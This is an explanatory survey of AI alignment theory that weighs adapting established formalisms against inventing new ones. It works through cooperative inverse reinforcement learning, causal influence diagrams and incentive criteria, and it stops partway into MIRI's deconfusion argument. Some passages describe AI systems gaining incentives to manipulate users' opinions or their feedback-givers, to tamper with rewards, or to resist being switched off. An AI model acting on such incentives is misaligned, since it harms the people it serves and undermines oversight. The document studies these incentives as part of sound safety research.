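# Adapting Existing Formalisms or Inventing New Ones in AI Alignment Theory

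## What the choice is and which concepts it involves

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Most of it is engineering, but some researchers also want a mathematical theory of alignment, and they must choose which mathematics to use. They can use definitions and theorems from other fields, adapting them where necessary, or they can define new mathematical objects because they think the existing ones leave out what matters. Alignment theorists have done both since the mid-2010s.

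### Alignment, and what a theory of it should supply

Researchers do not agree on a definition of alignment. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and note that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, the measurable stand-in that a system learns from. A cow detector that was trained only on cows on grass and misses cows on sand has an alignment problem by Shalev-Shwartz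 and Shashua's definition, but Soares and Fallenstein's term does not apply to it because it is not a smarter-than-human system.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a textbook example to show how a sensible-looking reward can go wrong. If a vacuum robot gets a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever.

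An engineer who sees the robot do this can change the reward. But for a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic, Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system should solve and exactly why this particular system should solve it. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea can say what a practical shortcut approximates and why it should work.

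Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead want a theory that relates a system's score on the proxy to its success at the real task and yields guarantees. So "a theory of alignment" can mean a description of the ideal or a bound that someone can compute. A researcher's choice of formal tools may well depend on which of these they want.

A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions and rules for stating questions exactly and proving theorems about them. An *established* formalism had its own literature, textbooks, reviewers and specialists before alignment researchers took it up. A *new* formalism is one whose central definitions alignment researchers created because they judged the existing ones inadequate.

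### Four established concepts and one umbrella

Four established concepts come up often, and the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk can introduce them all. The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

**Expected utility.** The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values being dry but burdened with an umbrella at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. These numbers are utilities. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, weighted by how probable the act makes each one:

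$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Under expected utility theory, taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice.

**The Markov decision process.** Real agents make many decisions, and early ones change what is possible later. Someone who leaves the umbrella at the office on a dry evening will not have it on a wet morning. A Markov decision process describes such situations with five parts: a set of states (today's weather and where the umbrella is), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for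 finding a policy that earns a high total reward. In the *partially observable* version, the agent sees only signs of the true state, such as a grey sky.

**Inverse reinforcement learning.** Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by seeking the reward from an agent's behaviour, assuming that behaviour is optimal. Suppose a neighbour knows the chance of rain and sees the walker take the umbrella. The neighbour can rule out utilities of 4, 2 and 8, even though they keep the same order of preference as before, because leaving the umbrella would then have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. But the neighbour cannot conclude that the utilities are 5, 0 and 10, because infinitely many other sets also fit, including one that gives zero to every outcome and so makes every act equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement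 Learning* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

Inverse reinforcement learning is also used well outside alignment. For instance, *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to cyber attackers.

Decision analysts developed the **influence diagram** in the mid-1970s. It is a graph with different kinds of nodes for decisions, uncertain events and utilities. In the walker's case, an arrow runs from the weather to the forecast, another from the forecast to the decision (the walker hears it before choosing), and one each from the weather and the decision to the walker's comfort. The graph makes it easy to ask what information is worth. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes the umbrella only when it will rain and expects a utility of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$ instead of 5, so the forecast is worth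 2. Without the arrow from forecast to decision, that gain disappears.

### From reuse to invention

The choice ranges from using an existing formalism unchanged to inventing a new one, and four pieces of work fall at different points in that range.

At one end of the range, a researcher applies an existing formalism unchanged to a question about AI. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) did roughly this in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They used influence diagrams whose arrows stand for causes and effects, which a decision analyst of the 1980s could have read. They applied these to a new question, which nodes an agent has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control, and found that the graph alone gives the answer. An employer could use such a graph to check whether a classifier for job applications has an incentive to use the applicant's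 ethnicity.

A researcher who finds the existing definitions too narrow can extend them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua did so with PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), a standard theory of how many examples a program needs in order to learn. In PAC learning there is one loss function $\ell$, which measures error, and one source of examples $\mathcal{D}$. The learner looks for a hypothesis $h$ with a low average loss $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single loss with a whole population $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements, each with its own loss, its own examples and a threshold $\tau$ of acceptable error. The learner now tries to minimise the chance of failing a requirement drawn at random:

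$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary driving and another collisions in hazardous situations. Once the car drives acceptably on quiet roads, further improvement there cannot make up for collisions. The general form of the new objective reduces to ordinary PAC learning when there is only one requirement. Extensions of a theory usually contain the original as a special case in this way.

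The old theory's style of result also carries over. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a finished model does on the whole population of requirements than on those it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this by average squared violation, with losses between 0 and 1. By their simplest theorem, the evaluator can get this estimate with 3,506 freshly drawn requirements with ten examples each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements.

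A researcher can go further and import mathematics from a field that has had little to do with AI. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the subject, discusses singular learning theory at length. This theory applies algebraic geometry to statistics. Classical statistics assumes that one isolated setting of a model's parameters fits best. Under that assumption, a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ data points has a complexity penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, so the best ones form curves or surfaces that may cross. Watanabe's theorem replaces $d/2$ with a number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, which depends on the geometry of the set of best settings. For example, if a model has two parameters $a$ and $b$ and its loss is $a^2b^2$, the loss is zero along both axes, and $\lambda$ is 1/2,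 whereas $d/2$ is 1.

The mathematics here is thoroughly established, but its connection to alignment is less well established. Alignment researchers want to know which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network will end up with, since these can behave differently after deployment. Watanabe's theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, and Levine lists as an open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent, the usual training method, will find.

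At the opposite extreme from adapting an existing formalism, a researcher defines new mathematical objects. The standard example is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities, revised over time, to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Few works sit exactly on one of these points. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) introduces a new kind of model by combining two old ones, the influence diagram and the structural causal model. Logical induction uses familiar notions such as market prices and efficient computation, but its central definition is new. A work can be roughly placed by how much a specialist from the older field would have to learn before they could check a proof in it.

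### Where things stood between 2014 and 2016

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) recalled that in 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was "pretty much the whole field of alignment". MIRI mainly worked on agent foundations, the study of what goals, beliefs, reasoning and choice are for an idealised agent.

The technical agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI that year covers six topics: how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, what makes a decision good, how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, how to build an agent that accepts correction, and how to teach a machine what to value. For most of these topics, the open problem is to find a definition. One such problem is to formally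 define the learning problem for an agent that its own environment computes.

Soares and Fallenstein were open to existing tools. They called inverse reinforcement learning a good start on teaching machines values, though it left many questions unanswered. They left program verification out of the agenda because an active community was already working on it. They chose problems they thought ordinary AI research might never solve.

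In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at Berkeley published the founding paper of the other path, adapting existing formalisms. They started from a problem with standard inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches its owner in the morning can learn that the owner wants coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. They recast the problem as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

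2016 is a reasonable year from which to compare the two paths' records, because the assistance game and logical induction both date from it and gave each path a substantial formal result for others to build on. Counting from 2014 would include two years in which MIRI was nearly alone in the field. Counting from 2000 would credit alignment theory with work done for other purposes, since Ng and Russell were interested in machines that learn skills from demonstrations and in the study of natural systems. The two paths were still not at equal starting points in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning already had sixteen years of algorithms. Agent foundations also had earlier results, including a 2014 proof that two programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

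### Two other distinctions

People often conflate the choice of formalism with the choice between theory and experiment. adamShimi's division of the field, for example, separates conceptual research, which tries to clarify notions such as deception and to find approaches to the problems that emerge, from applied research, which includes both testing ideas experimentally and adapting existing fields such as reinforcement learning.

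Whether a formalism is new is a separate question from whether researchers use it for proofs or experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended an established formalism and used it for both in a single paper. They proved that finding the best joint strategy in their game reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process with one decision-maker. They also ran a simulated navigation task, in which a robot learned the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that were merely efficient. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, commenting under adamShimi's post, pointed to research that MIRI began in 2017, which also used software experiments, in this case to search for new foundations for optimisation outside current machine learning. Bensinger suggested two separate axes, "prosaic AI vs. novel AI" and "whiteboards vs. code". His first axis concerns the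 novelty of the AI system, which is close to the novelty of the mathematics but not the same.

The difference between formal and informal work is also a separate matter. Many arguments about alignment are in prose and contain no theorem. Their writers may borrow concepts, for example from the economics of employers and employees, or coin their own, but they don't face a choice of formalism until they want exact definitions and proofs. A formalism is also not always the goal. adamShimi and Bensinger disagree about a good deal in that exchange, but both put clearer thinking, which they call "deconfusion", ahead of formalisation. Bensinger's example is Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, which Bensinger thinks mattered because it clarified what people meant by a cause. Pearl's definitions were also once new, and are now part of the established mathematics behind causal influence diagrams.

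## The case for extending established formalisms

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants alignment to be part of ordinary AI research. In a conference talk, Russell (2017) proposed to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". He offered three principles for such systems: a machine's only objective should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should treat human behaviour as the best evidence about them. Anyone who hopes to redirect a field has a reason to write in mathematics its researchers already know, though Russell leaves this reason implicit.

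Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell's doctoral student and the first author of the assistance-game paper, has been more open about his choice of tools. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he described how AI researchers began with a vague notion of intelligence and arrived at the Markov decision process as a "coordinating theory" of what a good agent is. The assistance game extends that theory one step towards alignment. Hadfield-Menell does not think the game is an accurate model of the world, since it treats human preferences as fixed and he does not claim to know what preferences really are. He looks for a related problem on which he can make technical progress and hopes that the insights transfer. He also thinks researchers should be humble about their ability to outthink the people who built the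 field.

Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of Oxford, who developed the theory of incentives in causal influence diagrams, give similar reasons. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, they and their colleagues count it as an advantage that they can draw on extensive existing research on causality and influence diagrams. They also hope that a precise common language will let knowledge about agents' incentives accumulate. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) adds a precedent from research on fairness. Early definitions of a fair algorithm were purely statistical. Later ones used causal models to require that a person's race or gender not affect a decision, and researchers then designed algorithms that meet this requirement. Carey hopes to do the same for controllability, since an overseer's instructions presumably cause a controllable system's actions.

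The explicit arguments are about tractability and a common language. Two more are mostly implicit in how these researchers work, namely that established fields supply reviewers who can find errors and collaborators who are already trained.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that he and his co-authors wanted to extend the Markov decision process "in the minimal way" that would account for a human and a robot that does not know the human's objective. The result, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL, 2016), is the simplest case of a broad class of models now called assistance games. The class also includes the off-switch game, which models whether a robot lets a human turn it off.

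Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the 2016 game as a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the parts of the formalism with a cooking task in which a human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which.

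- $S$ is the set of world states, here the quantities of bread, meat and tomatoes prepared so far.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient or does nothing.
- $T$ gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, here the two recipes. $R$ is the reward, which depends on the true parameter $\theta$ and which both players receive. It is 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.
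- $P_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states and parameters, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. The human and the robot both know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. From then on, both see the state, act, and see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward. Because they share a reward, the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the definition requires neither.

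### Reducing two players to one

The difficulty is that two decision-makers with different information have to plan together. Computer scientists already called this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and had proved that the general problem is NEXP-complete and that general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this complexity in five steps.

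1. They borrow an idea that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had published in a control theory journal in 2013. Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and who directs them both.
2. The coordinator does not know $\theta$, so it cannot pick the best action for the human. It picks a rule $\delta^H$ from parameters to actions, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to the $\theta$ that only she knows. For the robot, the coordinator simply picks an action.
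3. In general, a coordinator would have to keep track of everything each player has privately seen, and that grows with every step. In this game the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns once at the start. The hidden state is therefore just the pair $(s, \theta)$, and there are only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ such pairs.
4. After each step the coordinator sees the human's action $a^H$ and updates its belief $b$ about $\theta$. It discards every parameter under which the rule would have produced a different action, and rescales the rest:

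$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta^H(\theta) = a^H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. The coordinator is now a single agent that acts under uncertainty about a hidden state, which is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward, so an optimal policy for the coordinator yields an optimal pair for the players.

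If the coordinator gives the soup-or-sandwich rule from the second step and sees tomatoes, it becomes certain of soup, but if it gives the rule "prepare bread either way", it learns nothing.

The coordinator has the same information as the robot, so the robot can do this bookkeeping itself. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the robot does not need to remember how it came to that belief.

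The reduction enlarges the action space. The coordinator chooses among all possible rules for the human, so it has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ actions. With three ingredients, each player has four options, so two recipes give $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ actions and six recipes give 16,384.

### What the reduction makes available

Once the game is a POMDP, decades of algorithms for POMDPs apply to it. Malik and colleagues, a group that included Russell and Hadfield-Menell, adapted three of these and removed most of the price. A standard algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and computes the value of each plan the robot might follow. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do next. The human knows the true state, including her own recipe. The algorithm can therefore work out her best reply to the plan directly, without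 trying every rule:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here $s$ includes the recipe, and $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of plan $\sigma$ if $s$ is the true state. The adapted algorithm searches only over the robot's own actions. With two ingredients and three recipes, it took 0.111 seconds, compared with 394.5 seconds for the standard algorithm. The standard algorithm ran out of memory with four recipes, while the adapted one solved the problem with six in about 0.3 seconds.

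Malik and colleagues also reused existing proofs. To prove that two approximate algorithms still converge, they show that the modified problem behaves like an ordinary POMDP and then cite theorems that the algorithms' inventors published in 2003 and 2010. They could drop the unrealistic assumption that the human never makes mistakes by changing only one part of the formula, replacing the maximum with an average over her likely actions.

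The solutions also contained behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one case, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing bread would have been ambiguous. The robot can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. With this signalling, the pair always made the right meal. A robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, paired with a human who acted as if alone, failed up to half the time.

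Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used an example about office supplies to prove that such signalling can benefit the human overall, even though it makes her own action less valuable. A human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she will do what is best in isolation, which is to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

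In general, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, not only when it is exactly one half. This matters for alignment because people who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to behave differently from how standard algorithms assume they will.

This is a strong example of the tractability argument. A question about aligning a machine with a person turned out to be a special case of a problem that control theorists had studied, and its structure made it much easier than the general case. However, that structure comes from assuming that the human knows $\theta$ fully from the start. The reduction also treats both players as if someone could program them to follow a joint plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in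 reality". The problem is also only relatively tractable. Nine years after the first paper, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

Hadfield-Menell answers the first worry by saying that researchers can relax such assumptions one at a time. On the AXRP podcast, he gave the example of a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. If a robot treats the visitor's first choice of drink as a settled preference, it will serve the wrong drink from then on. In a later model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, he and Lawrence Chan let the human learn her own preferences by trying things out while the robot learns alongside her.

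### Incentives in a causal graph

Everitt and Carey instead start by asking what a system will have an incentive to influence, given its objective and its place in the world. Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gets a reward for clicks. The designers want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make the user's clicks more predictable.

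Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the situation as a causal influence diagram with five nodes:

- *Original user opinions* has arrows to *model of original opinions* and to *influenced user opinions*.
- *Model of original opinions* has an arrow to *posts to show*, the decision, because the system consults the model when it chooses.
- *Posts to show* has arrows to *influenced user opinions* and to *clicks*.
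- *Influenced user opinions* has an arrow to *clicks*, the utility.

They then define an **instrumental control incentive**. Informally, the system has one on a variable $X$ if it can gain or lose utility by way of its effect on $X$. The formal definition separates that effect from everything else the decision does. Let $U$ be the utility when the system follows an optimal policy. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the system acts as usual but $X$ takes that value. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the system observes ($\mathbf{pa}^D$),

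$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

In an invented example, political posts polarise the user and apolitical posts do not. A polarised user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6, and a calm user with probability 0.3. Either user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.4. The best policy is to show political posts, which gives an expected click rate of 0.6. If the system still showed political posts but the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the expected rate would fall to 0.3. Part of the system's success therefore comes through its effect on the user's opinions, so it has an incentive to influence them.

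Nobody designing a real system would know these probabilities, but an engineer can still check for the incentive, because Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the graph. A graph with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. In the recommender's graph, *influenced user opinions* meets the criterion because it lies on a directed path from *posts to show* to *clicks*. The system would also gain if it could set the user's original opinions, but no directed path leads to them from the decision, so *original user opinions* does not meet the criterion.

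The criterion also suggests a repair. Everitt, Carey and colleagues replace *clicks* with *predicted clicks*, which a separately trained model estimates from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from *influenced user opinions* to the utility. With the invented numbers, the system would expect 0.3 from political posts and 0.4 from apolitical ones, since its reward no longer depends on whether the user becomes polarised. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but the system gains nothing from that. The repair works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Training the model on people whose opinions earlier posts had changed would bring the problem back, so Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

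### Sound and complete

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that the criterion is both sound and complete, and a designer gets something different from each property.

*Soundness* means that if there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision doesn't affect $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. The designer of the repaired recommender can therefore be sure that it lacks the incentive, provided the graph is right.

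*Completeness* means that if there is a path, then some set of probabilities that fits the graph produces the incentive. Proving this requires constructing such probabilities for any graph with a path. No test that uses only the graph can do better, because one that ruled out the incentive in more graphs would sometimes be wrong. But a path doesn't prove that a particular system has the incentive. If opinions happened to have no effect on clicks, the original recommender would have no incentive to change them.

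*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that looking only at a graph's structure makes modelling easier. But the structure doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt, Carey and colleagues list this among the method's limits, along with the need to know the causal relationships and the difficulty of representing relationships that change over time.

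### What they inherited and what they made

Much of this theory is older than AI alignment. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, defined the value of information in 1966. Ross Shachter later discussed the value of control, what a decision-maker would gain by being able to set a variable. Judea Pearl supplied the nested counterfactuals in the definition above and the structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of random factors outside the model. In Pearl's terms, an instrumental control incentive is a natural indirect effect of the decision on the utility through $X$. Philip Dawid combined Pearl's kind of model with influence diagrams in 2002.

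Everitt, Carey and colleagues made Dawid's combination formal and set out in an appendix which parts were old.

| Concept | Question about a variable | Definition | Graphical test | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain by knowing it before deciding? | Howard, 1966 | Inherited | Soundness inherited; first correct completeness proof |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain by setting it? | Shachter, 1986 | New; an incomplete version existed | New |
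| Response incentive | Do all optimal policies respond to changes in it? | New | New | New |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent gain by influencing it? | New | New | New |

The diagrams also had to work differently. In the older literature, two diagrams could count as equally good if they gave the same probabilities under every policy. Suppose the posts completely determine the user's opinions. A decision analyst could then predict clicks from the posts alone and leave out the arrow from opinions to clicks without getting any probability wrong. But this would remove the path through opinions from the diagram, and the warning would be lost. The appendix to *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses such cases to argue that the arrows must reflect the environment's full causal structure.

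So people who extend an established formalism also invent, but most of their inventions are short definitions built from parts that a specialist in causal models already knows, and their proofs use known lemmas.

### One notation for rival proposals

By 2019, alignment researchers had proposed several ways to build safe advanced systems, each with its own concepts. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg drew them all as causal influence diagrams. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, a repeating pattern of states, actions and rewards, and changed it to fit each proposal.

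Their comparison of CIRL with reward modelling shows what this achieves. Both proposals aim to have a machine learn what a person wants, and they are hard to tell apart in prose. In reward modelling, people give feedback on a system's past behaviour, and that feedback trains a model that supplies the system's rewards. The diagram for reward modelling therefore has arrows from past behaviour to feedback and from feedback to reward. Because the system's decisions can affect its reward through the feedback, it may have an incentive to influence the people giving that feedback. In the diagram for CIRL, the reward depends directly on the human's true parameter $\theta$, and no arrow runs from the machine's actions to $\theta$. The machine also never sees its reward, so it may still be uncertain at the end how well it did.

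They treated question-answering systems in the same way. If people trust a system that predicts share prices, its prediction that a company's shares will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company and so come true. The diagram contains a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. One earlier proposal, the counterfactual oracle, cuts this path by basing the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. Everitt, Carey and colleagues later found that several proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their own rewards also work by cutting a causal link, although their inventors had not used causal analysis.

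The translation was imperfect. Diagrams of this kind assume agents that choose rationally, so they do not highlight problems caused by limited reasoning or by inputs designed to fool a system. Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a single powerful agent with many limited services also fit awkwardly, because the collection as a whole is not naturally an agent.

CIRL is another candidate for the common language. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that it is a "uniting framework" under which he can understand the other approaches. He reads debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, as one choice of strategy for the human and one for the machine. Having two candidates is less of a problem because a researcher who knows one language can learn the other fairly quickly. Both grew out of standard decision theory, and CIRL itself has a causal influence diagram. The vocabulary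 of causal influence diagrams has also lasted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to install incentives in AI assistants, explains its contribution by contrasting it with response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

### Reviewers who can find errors

The 2016 assistance-game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates the argument from reviewers, because the leading machine learning conference it went to published the reviews. One of the four reviewers thought the proof of the reduction was either wrong or unclear, because it claimed that the robot could simulate the coordinator, but by the paper's own definition the coordinator also chooses a rule for the human. Another noticed that the paper and its supplement described the coordinator's states differently, and asked for a formal definition. Reviewers did not need to have thought about alignment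 before to object to individual lines like these. A third found the theorems not particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. All four reported that they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well, but the published reviews do not settle whether the proof was wrong.

Causal influence diagrams offer better evidence, because work on them uncovered an error in an earlier proof. In 1999 Nielsen and Jensen published an attempted proof about the value of information. They showed that an observation could be statistically related to utility and concluded that it could be worth having, which does not follow. In the umbrella example, a forecast that moves the chance of rain only between 0.55 and 0.65 carries information about how comfortable the walker will be, but it is worth nothing because taking the umbrella is the better choice at both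 values. Everitt and his co-authors found and closed the gap. After they posted their result, two groups of causality researchers proved it independently in 2020.

Alignment researchers' own definitions also contained errors. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the "intervention incentives" of 2019 covered events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, such as a change in the user's original opinions. Everitt was an author of both papers, so the correction did not come from outsiders. But decision analysts already had a name for the 2019 concept, the value of control. The 2021 paper adopts that name and keeps a separate concept for what an agent can actually influence.

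Relying on reviewers from an established field also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine were part of the motivation for the 2016 paper, but that this motivation could not have got through peer review in 2015. The reviewers could check the proofs, but their field was not yet ready to hear the reasons for them.

### Collaborators and students

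Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, observes that shared concepts such as probability and utility have connected AI strongly to control theory, economics, operations research and statistics. He does not present these connections as a reason to prefer one formalism for alignment over another, but he does rely on them. In slides on extending his theory, he links the case of many humans to economics and moral philosophy, and the case of irrational humans to cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Specialists in these fields could start work on each extension without first learning a new mathematics.

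Some of this has happened with causal models. Sanghack Lee co-wrote one of the two independent proofs of 2020, and Carey's thesis lists Lee as a collaborator. Carey's doctorate, on incentives and the problem of shutting down an AI system, was in statistics, where researchers already studied causal graphs. When Everitt and colleagues posted their progress report online, a researcher who works on causal models replied with papers on effects that run along particular paths. One of the authors answered that a paper looked relevant to their work in a different context, and added, "that's the benefit of speaking the same language!"

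These cases support the claim that someone trained for another purpose can contribute to this work soon after encountering it. Because they are individual cases, they do not show how many people the approach has drawn in.

### Where the borrowed mathematics gives no answer

Hadfield-Menell acknowledges that his tools have not helped him define alignment for agents with limited abilities. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described a chess program that plays on its owner's behalf and looks only three moves ahead. It correctly recognises a win, so in one sense it shares its owner's goal. But it compares unfinished positions by a rule of thumb, which an enemy could have chosen to make it lose, so it is unclear whether the program is partly aligned with its owner. He can easily define alignment between two perfectly rational agents as ranking the alternatives in the same way. For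 a limited agent, he could write down many properties using the mathematics of sequential decisions, but he does not know which of them should count as alignment.

He had similar difficulty with embedded agency, MIRI's programme for studying agents that are part of the world they reason about. He found it the hardest of the approaches he compared to fit into his framework. He did not fully understand its assumptions or how they related to the systems people would actually build, and he admitted that he could not say what an agent is in the physical world.

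## The case for inventing new mathematics

Researchers at MIRI start from the kind of question that Hadfield-Menell could not answer with his tools. They think such questions remain open because nobody yet has the concepts to ask them properly. In their view, someone must invent those concepts before there is anything to adapt. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, argued for this view between 2015 and 2018.

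### Deconfusion

In an update on MIRI's research plans, Nate Soares (2018) defined deconfusion as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity. By age twenty Soares no longer was, although he was a weaker mathematician, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor developed. In Cantor's theory, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off exactly. The whole numbers plus eight more objects can be paired off with the whole numbers alone, so adding 8 leaves the size unchanged. Infinity can't be subtracted from both sides because subtraction has no general meaning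 for infinite sizes.

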